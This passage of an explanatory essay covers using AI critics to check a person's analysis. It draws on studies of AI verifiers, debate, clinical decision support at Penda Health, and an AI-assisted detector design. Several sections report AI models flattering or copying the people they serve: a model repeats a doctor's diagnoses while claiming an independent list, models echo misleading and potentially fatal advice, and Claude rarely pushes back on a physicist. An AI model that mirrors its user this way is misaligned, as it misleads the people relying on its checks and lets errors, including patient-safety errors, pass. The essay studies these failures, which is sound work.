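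Shared errors also affect how many flaws both critics miss. Each critic alone misses 2 of the 10 flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss an average of 0.4 flaws, compared with 2 if they always miss the same ones. The published measurements cover answers to multiple-choice questions rather than objections, so they don't show how often two AI critics would make the same false objection to a sales report.

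### AIs that check each other without a person

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), who developed the acceptance rule for random checks, also tested a looser version in *Trust but Verify*, with an AI as the checker. One AI, the prover, answers a question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. A second AI, the verifier, can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim. They wanted to know whether answers that the verifier accepted unchanged were right more often than the rest.

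The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that these models got wrong much more often.

| Prover and verifier | Test | Accepted unchanged | Right if accepted unchanged | Right otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
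| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

The verifier's approval was useful for most pairs, but in the last row the answers it accepted were right less often than those it didn't. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged answers it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. They describe this reversal as a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but they detected it by comparing the accuracy of accepted and other answers, which requires an answer key. Someone using the pair on new questions would see only which answers Haiku approved, so they couldn't detect the reversal this way.

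Using a second model also wasn't clearly better than asking the first model the same question repeatedly. When the researchers asked Sonnet each GPQA question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. Haiku's checks needed fewer than half as many model calls, but the answers it accepted were less accurate. The two methods caught different errors. Answers that passed both were right 96.3% of the time, but only 54% of the questions had an answer that did.

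A good objection doesn't help if nobody acts on it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising copies of one model to solve 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In the first, a planner, a solver and a reviewer worked in sequence. In the second, three equal partners discussed a shared answer, and all had to approve it. The table also shows what happened when a reviewer or partner raised an objection.

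| Outcome | Separate reviewer | Equal partners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objections that identified a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful objections that changed the answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Correct answers kept despite a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The separate reviewer was more accurate, but the solver usually ignored it, even when it was right. Ignoring it also kept the solver from abandoning correct answers when the reviewer objected to them wrongly. The equal partners solved more problems overall, but the two arrangements differed in several other ways, so the response to objections may not fully explain the difference.

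Yang and colleagues then required the solver to acknowledge each objection. This made things worse, and useful objections changed the answer only 17.5% of the time. If the analyst has one AI revise her report in response to another's objections, she should compare the old and new text, because a reply that thanks the reviewer for a good point is no evidence that the report has changed.

### When a second AI saves work

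A second AI can replace part of the person's checking if its errors differ enough from the first AI's. The analyst can estimate how much they differ by running both AIs on old reports whose faults she knows and counting how many of the first AI's unsound objections the second supports. She needs several reports, because with only nine unsound objections she could easily mistake a poor pair for a good one. Choosing models from different companies is a reasonable start, but it doesn't guarantee different errors.

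Giving the second AI evidence that the first didn't have also helps. If the second AI can search the property department's records, the analyst only has to confirm the entry it quotes. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Two AIs that have seen only the analyst's report have less information about the branches than she does.

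Asking the second AI for its own list of objections usually creates more work. In the example with 100 claims, two independent critics would together flag an average of 9.6 flawed claims and 17.1 correct ones. The analyst would have about 27 objections to check instead of 17, and only 36% would be sound. Even with her careful rulings, 4.8 errors would remain, slightly more than the 4.6 with one critic. The two lists together would include more of the flaws, but the second would help only if she could reject more of the unsound objections. Comparing several chatbots' answers didn't save Tukkinen any time either.

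A debate is also less likely to save work when the dispute is about a judgement. Two AIs could argue for pages about whether an assessment of Jefferson gives slavery too little weight, and the professor would still have to read both sides and decide for herself. The exchange might improve her decision by giving her the best case for each view, but the decision would probably take her longer.

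## Who goes first, who decides, and how has this worked in practice?

The analyst should write down her conclusion and her reasons before she sees the AI's view. The AI then has an argument to criticise, and she has an independent judgement to compare with its answer. If she first asks the AI whether the training worked, she may build her report around its reply, and the AI would then partly be reviewing its own work when it criticises the report.

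### A trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors' performance depends on whether they or the AI goes first. Seventy US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, spent an hour on up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had told to compare its analysis with the doctor's and criticise each diagnosis.

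Of the doctors, 27 saw the AI's analysis first and averaged 85%. The other 43 wrote their answers using ordinary references such as PubMed, pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and then kept or revised those answers. They averaged 75% before seeing the AI's reply and 82% afterwards. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results and 90% according to its abstract.

The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about ten points. On final diagnoses and next steps, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. So the trial doesn't support the idea that people reach better answers by going first.

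That makes sense when the AI is better at the task than the person, because starting from its answer will help more often than it hurts. The analyst's case is different because the AI sees the memo and the list of openings only if she provides them. Everett and colleagues also cite *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment in clinical imaging, as evidence that people who see an AI's view first anchor on it, meaning their own judgement stays too close to it.

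Going first also shows what the AI changed. After the doctors who went first read the AI's reply, their scores on final diagnoses and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. That comparison isn't possible for the other group, because those doctors never recorded what they thought without the AI. However, some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

### The AI can copy the person

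Everett and colleagues told the AI to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's answers. They checked whether it did so in a sample of 58 case sessions covering two of the patients. When the AI had seen a doctor's three diagnoses, its supposedly independent list included all three in 48% of cases. When it had not seen them, its list matched those of doctors working on the same patients only 3% of the time. A doctor who finds all her diagnoses in the AI's list may take this as confirmation when the AI has merely repeated them.

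An AI that copies a person's reasoning does more damage when the person is wrong. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models saw either an expert's reasoning or that of an imaginary clinician who had missed the right diagnosis. With the expert's reasoning, they included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, though they could have copied it from the expert's list. With the misleading reasoning, they included it 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o's rate fell by almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed.

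The models also repeated bad advice. Even at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 repeated about 26% of the misleading next steps that doctors had rated as potentially fatal. Lopez and colleagues then ran each model 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32% to 5% on average. But the same filter could remove a sound objection that an AI critic raises only occasionally.

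Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also helped. In the three models tested this way, it recovered accuracy lost to misleading reasoning while keeping the benefit of expert reasoning. The analyst should therefore record how confident she is, but she probably shouldn't tell the AI if she is very confident.

She can get both an independent answer and criticism by using two separate conversations and revealing her conclusion only in the second.

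### The safety net at Penda Health

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship treat most patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that checks the clinician's notes, tests, diagnosis and prescriptions during a visit. It runs whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of these fields, so the clinician always enters something before the AI comments.

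The AI responds with one of three colours. Green means no concerns. Yellow means a moderate concern that the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety concern, such as missing vital signs or an unnecessary antibiotic. The clinician must read and acknowledge a red response before continuing, but still makes every decision.

Penda had to adjust both when the AI gave feedback and how much it flagged. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button for feedback, which they did in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct advice. Penda then tried running the checks when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The AI also raised too many red alerts about incomplete patient histories. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed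 the clinicians' work too much, so Penda made the rule more lenient.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. The improvement was larger after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool.

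Over the study, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the group with AI. Clinicians may have learned to avoid the mistakes or to write notes that did not trigger the alert. The error ratings have a similar weakness, because they came from notes that the AI had helped to improve. Several researchers also worked for Penda or OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

### Better notes, but no clear change for patients

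A later randomised trial measured what happened to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

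Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. The diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the records were better with AI, much as in the earlier study.

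The trial also shows what happens when people make the final decision. A panel of experienced Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 918 pieces of advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They then judged whether the clinician had been justified in following or not following the advice. The table uses the counts from the paper's flow diagram.

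| What the clinician did | Red alerts | Justified | Not justified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed part of it | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

The panel judged that clinicians were wrong in 92% of the cases where they ignored the advice. It found following only part of the advice almost as hard to justify. This is strong evidence that requiring people to acknowledge an objection doesn't ensure they will deal with it.

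The panel may have judged some clinicians too harshly, because it worked from records and the clinicians had met the patients. A clinician might have known that a patient couldn't afford a test. If clinicians had recorded a reason for each rejection, the panel could have taken such knowledge into account.

### Feedback to peer reviewers

Peer reviewers' criticism of papers can itself be poor. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, an AI conference that received 11,603 papers. An AI gave feedback on more than 20,000 reviews, looking for three common kinds of problem. The organisers mainly hoped to reduce the number of uninformative reviews.

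The reviewer submitted a review first, and the system sent feedback about an hour later if the feedback passed automatic tests. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could revise the review or ignore the feedback.

This is a sensible arrangement for minor objections. The tests can remove some unsound feedback before it takes up anyone's time, and reviewers can admit a mistake privately. But a reviewer who dismisses sound feedback doesn't have to explain why. As with programmers' changes to their code, a count of revised reviews wouldn't show whether the feedback was sound. The random assignment allows a better check, in which people compare reviews from the two groups without knowing which ones received feedback.

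### A physicist questions the AI

The person's role is easier to see when the AI makes the proposal. *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (Young, 2026) describes a long conversation in which Claude designed a detector for a proposed particle collider near Geneva and Young, a physicist at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, questioned each part of the design.

Claude had chosen an instrument that measures particle energies in a very cold liquid. Young asked how thick the cooling vessel was. Particles have to pass through the vessel before the instrument can measure them, which would have cancelled the liquid's advantage in precision, so Claude switched to crystals. Claude had also chosen an advanced technology for detecting muons, a type of particle, though a simpler one met the requirements. The main design changed in six major ways. According to Young, his questions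 drove the key changes, and Claude quickly did the follow-up calculations.

Claude rarely defended its choices when Young challenged them, and rarely raised a concern he hadn't asked about. Young would have liked more resistance, since many design choices have no clear right answer. Claude's agreement is also weak evidence that his objections were sound.

When Young edited the report with an AI, more problems emerged that had not come up in the conversation, including inconsistent numbers and unsupported quantitative claims. The analyst should therefore reread her whole report after dealing with the objections, and check that any figure she corrected in one place is correct everywhere else.

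Nobody has simulated the new design, so the case can't show that it is better than the first one. Claude also drafted the assessment of its own contribution, although Young reviewed it. The account is most useful for showing how an expert's short questions can expose an AI's unexamined assumptions.

### Who has to prove what

If the AI claims that two trained branches opened new sites, it should provide the evidence. The analyst shouldn't have to search every property record because the AI mentioned a possibility. But she is telling the board that the training raised sales, so she has to show that her comparison was fair, even if the AI can't prove it was unfair.

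Once the AI has provided evidence, she should have to answer it with something another person can check, such as "the property department's list shows no new site at either branch", and not just "I disagree".

The AI should also have a chance to respond when she rejects an objection, in case she has misread the evidence. One reply is enough, because how long an AI persists is weak evidence of whether it is right. In a study by Lopez and colleagues, simulated clinicians disputed the models' diagnoses, and some models gave in easily while others hardly moved. Further replies would also give the AI more chances to talk her out of a correct ruling. If its reply contains no new evidence and identifies no mistake in her reason, her rejection should stand.

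### The last word, a written reason or a third reader

Letting the person make the final decision is quick, and it makes clear who is responsible for it. It works well when the person knows things the AI doesn't. At Penda, however, it also let clinicians dismiss a lot of good advice.

Requiring a written reason adds a little work, and it may make the person notice that she doesn't have a reason. But people can write a plausible reason for almost any decision, and none of these studies tested whether requiring one leads to better rulings. The main benefit is probably that somebody else can check the reason later.

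A third reader can check the analyst's ruling before the decision takes effect. Agweyu and colleagues used a similar arrangement to classify treatment failures. Two doctors judged each case independently and discussed any disagreement, and a third decided if they still couldn't agree. The doctors didn't know whether the patient's clinician had used AI. The analyst's third reader should likewise see the evidence without knowing who made each argument, if possible, and shouldn't work for her.

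Whether a third reader helps depends on how often the first person rejects sound objections. In the earlier example, an AI critic raises 8 sound objections and 9 unsound ones to a report with 10 flaws. After the careful person rules on them, the report has 4.6 errors on average. Suppose a third reader, equally careful but making independent mistakes, reviews everything she rejected. The rejected objections include, on average, 0.8 sound ones and 7.2 unsound ones. The third reader repairs 0.7 flaws but spoils 1.4 correct claims, so the report ends up with 5.3 errors.

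A stubborn person who upholds only 40% of sound objections and 5% of unsound ones would leave about 7.3 errors, and the same third reader would reduce them to 4.6. The third reader is therefore most useful for people who reject too many objections, or for alerts like Penda's, where nearly all the advice was good.

A third reader who reviewed only outright rejections would still miss many problems. At Penda, that reader would have seen the 214 cases in which clinicians wrongly ignored the advice, but not the 487 in which they wrongly followed only part of it. If an objection asks for two changes, the person should rule on each separately.

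### What to do when nobody knows

The analyst should choose a default outcome for unresolved objections before she sees any objections. Otherwise she may let a conclusion stand despite unresolved doubts only when she likes the conclusion.

The default should depend on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the objection is sound, L the loss from going ahead if it is, and D the cost of waiting until someone can settle it. Waiting is worthwhile when

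p × L > D.

Suppose training every branch would waste £300,000 if the objection is sound, and waiting would cost £50,000. She should wait if she thinks the chance that it's sound is above about 17%. She only has to judge whether the chance is above or below that figure. If the report were for a staff newsletter, a mistake would do little harm, and she could publish it with a sentence about the doubt.

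### The sales report from start to finish

The procedure below combines parts that researchers have studied separately with parts, such as the single reply, that rest mainly on the arguments above. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

**1. The analyst writes down her claim before opening the AI.** It reads, "The training raised sales at the 20 trained branches." She lists her assumptions that the trained and untrained branches would have grown equally fast without the training and that nothing else changed at the trained ones, and she notes that she is 80% confident. Because the board may pay to train every branch, she also writes down a default, which is not to recommend the full programme if an objection that could overturn the claim remains unresolved.

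**2. She asks for objections with evidence.** She first asks the AI for its own answer in a separate conversation, without showing it hers. Then she starts a new conversation and gives it the claim, the assumptions and the relevant records, but not how confident she is. She asks for up to five objections that would change the conclusion. For each one, the AI must identify the step it disputes and either quote its evidence or say which record would settle the matter. She also asks it to check how head office chose the branches and what else changed that quarter, and tells it that it may report no fault.

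**3. She rules on each objection and gives a reason.** The AI raises three objections, and she checks the records before ruling on them. She then shows the AI her reasons for any rejections and lets it reply once. The table shows the results.

| Objection | The AI's evidence | Her ruling and reason | After the AI's reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head office chose branches that were already growing | The memo says it chose "priority branches" | Rejected: she takes "priority" to mean large | Upheld: the AI quotes an appendix that defines priority branches by recent growth |
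| Two trained branches opened new sites | A local news story | Rejected: the property list shows that the sites belong to untrained branches | Rejected: the AI has no new evidence |
| The trained branches may have cut their prices | None, but the price records would settle it | Unresolved: some of the records are missing | No reply needed |

If she had still rejected the first objection after reading the appendix, a colleague in finance would have read the memo and both arguments and made the final decision. The objection about new sites affects only two branches, so she can decide that one herself.

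**4. Revise the claim and apply the default.** She compares the trained branches with untrained ones that had been growing at the same pace, and finds that the trained branches grew one percentage point faster. Because this is a new claim, she has the AI critic review it too. The question about prices is still unresolved, so she reports the one-point difference, says that price cuts might explain it, and recommends training ten more branches before the company decides about the rest. She reads the report through before sending it and finds that the summary still gives the old growth figure.

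**5. She keeps a record** of the objections, rulings and reasons in a spreadsheet outside the chat. Young lost access to his conversation with Claude when it became too long for the platform. Three months later, a manager finds the missing price records, which show no price cuts at the trained branches. She changes the ruling on that objection to "rejected" and tells the board.

She can also use the record to see whether she tends to reject sound objections or uphold unsound ones. But she will mostly hear about mistakes that caused trouble, so she should occasionally pick some old rulings at random and have a colleague recheck them. If the colleague finds 2 mistakes in 20 rulings, her true error rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%, so she will need many more rechecked rulings to tell whether she is improving.
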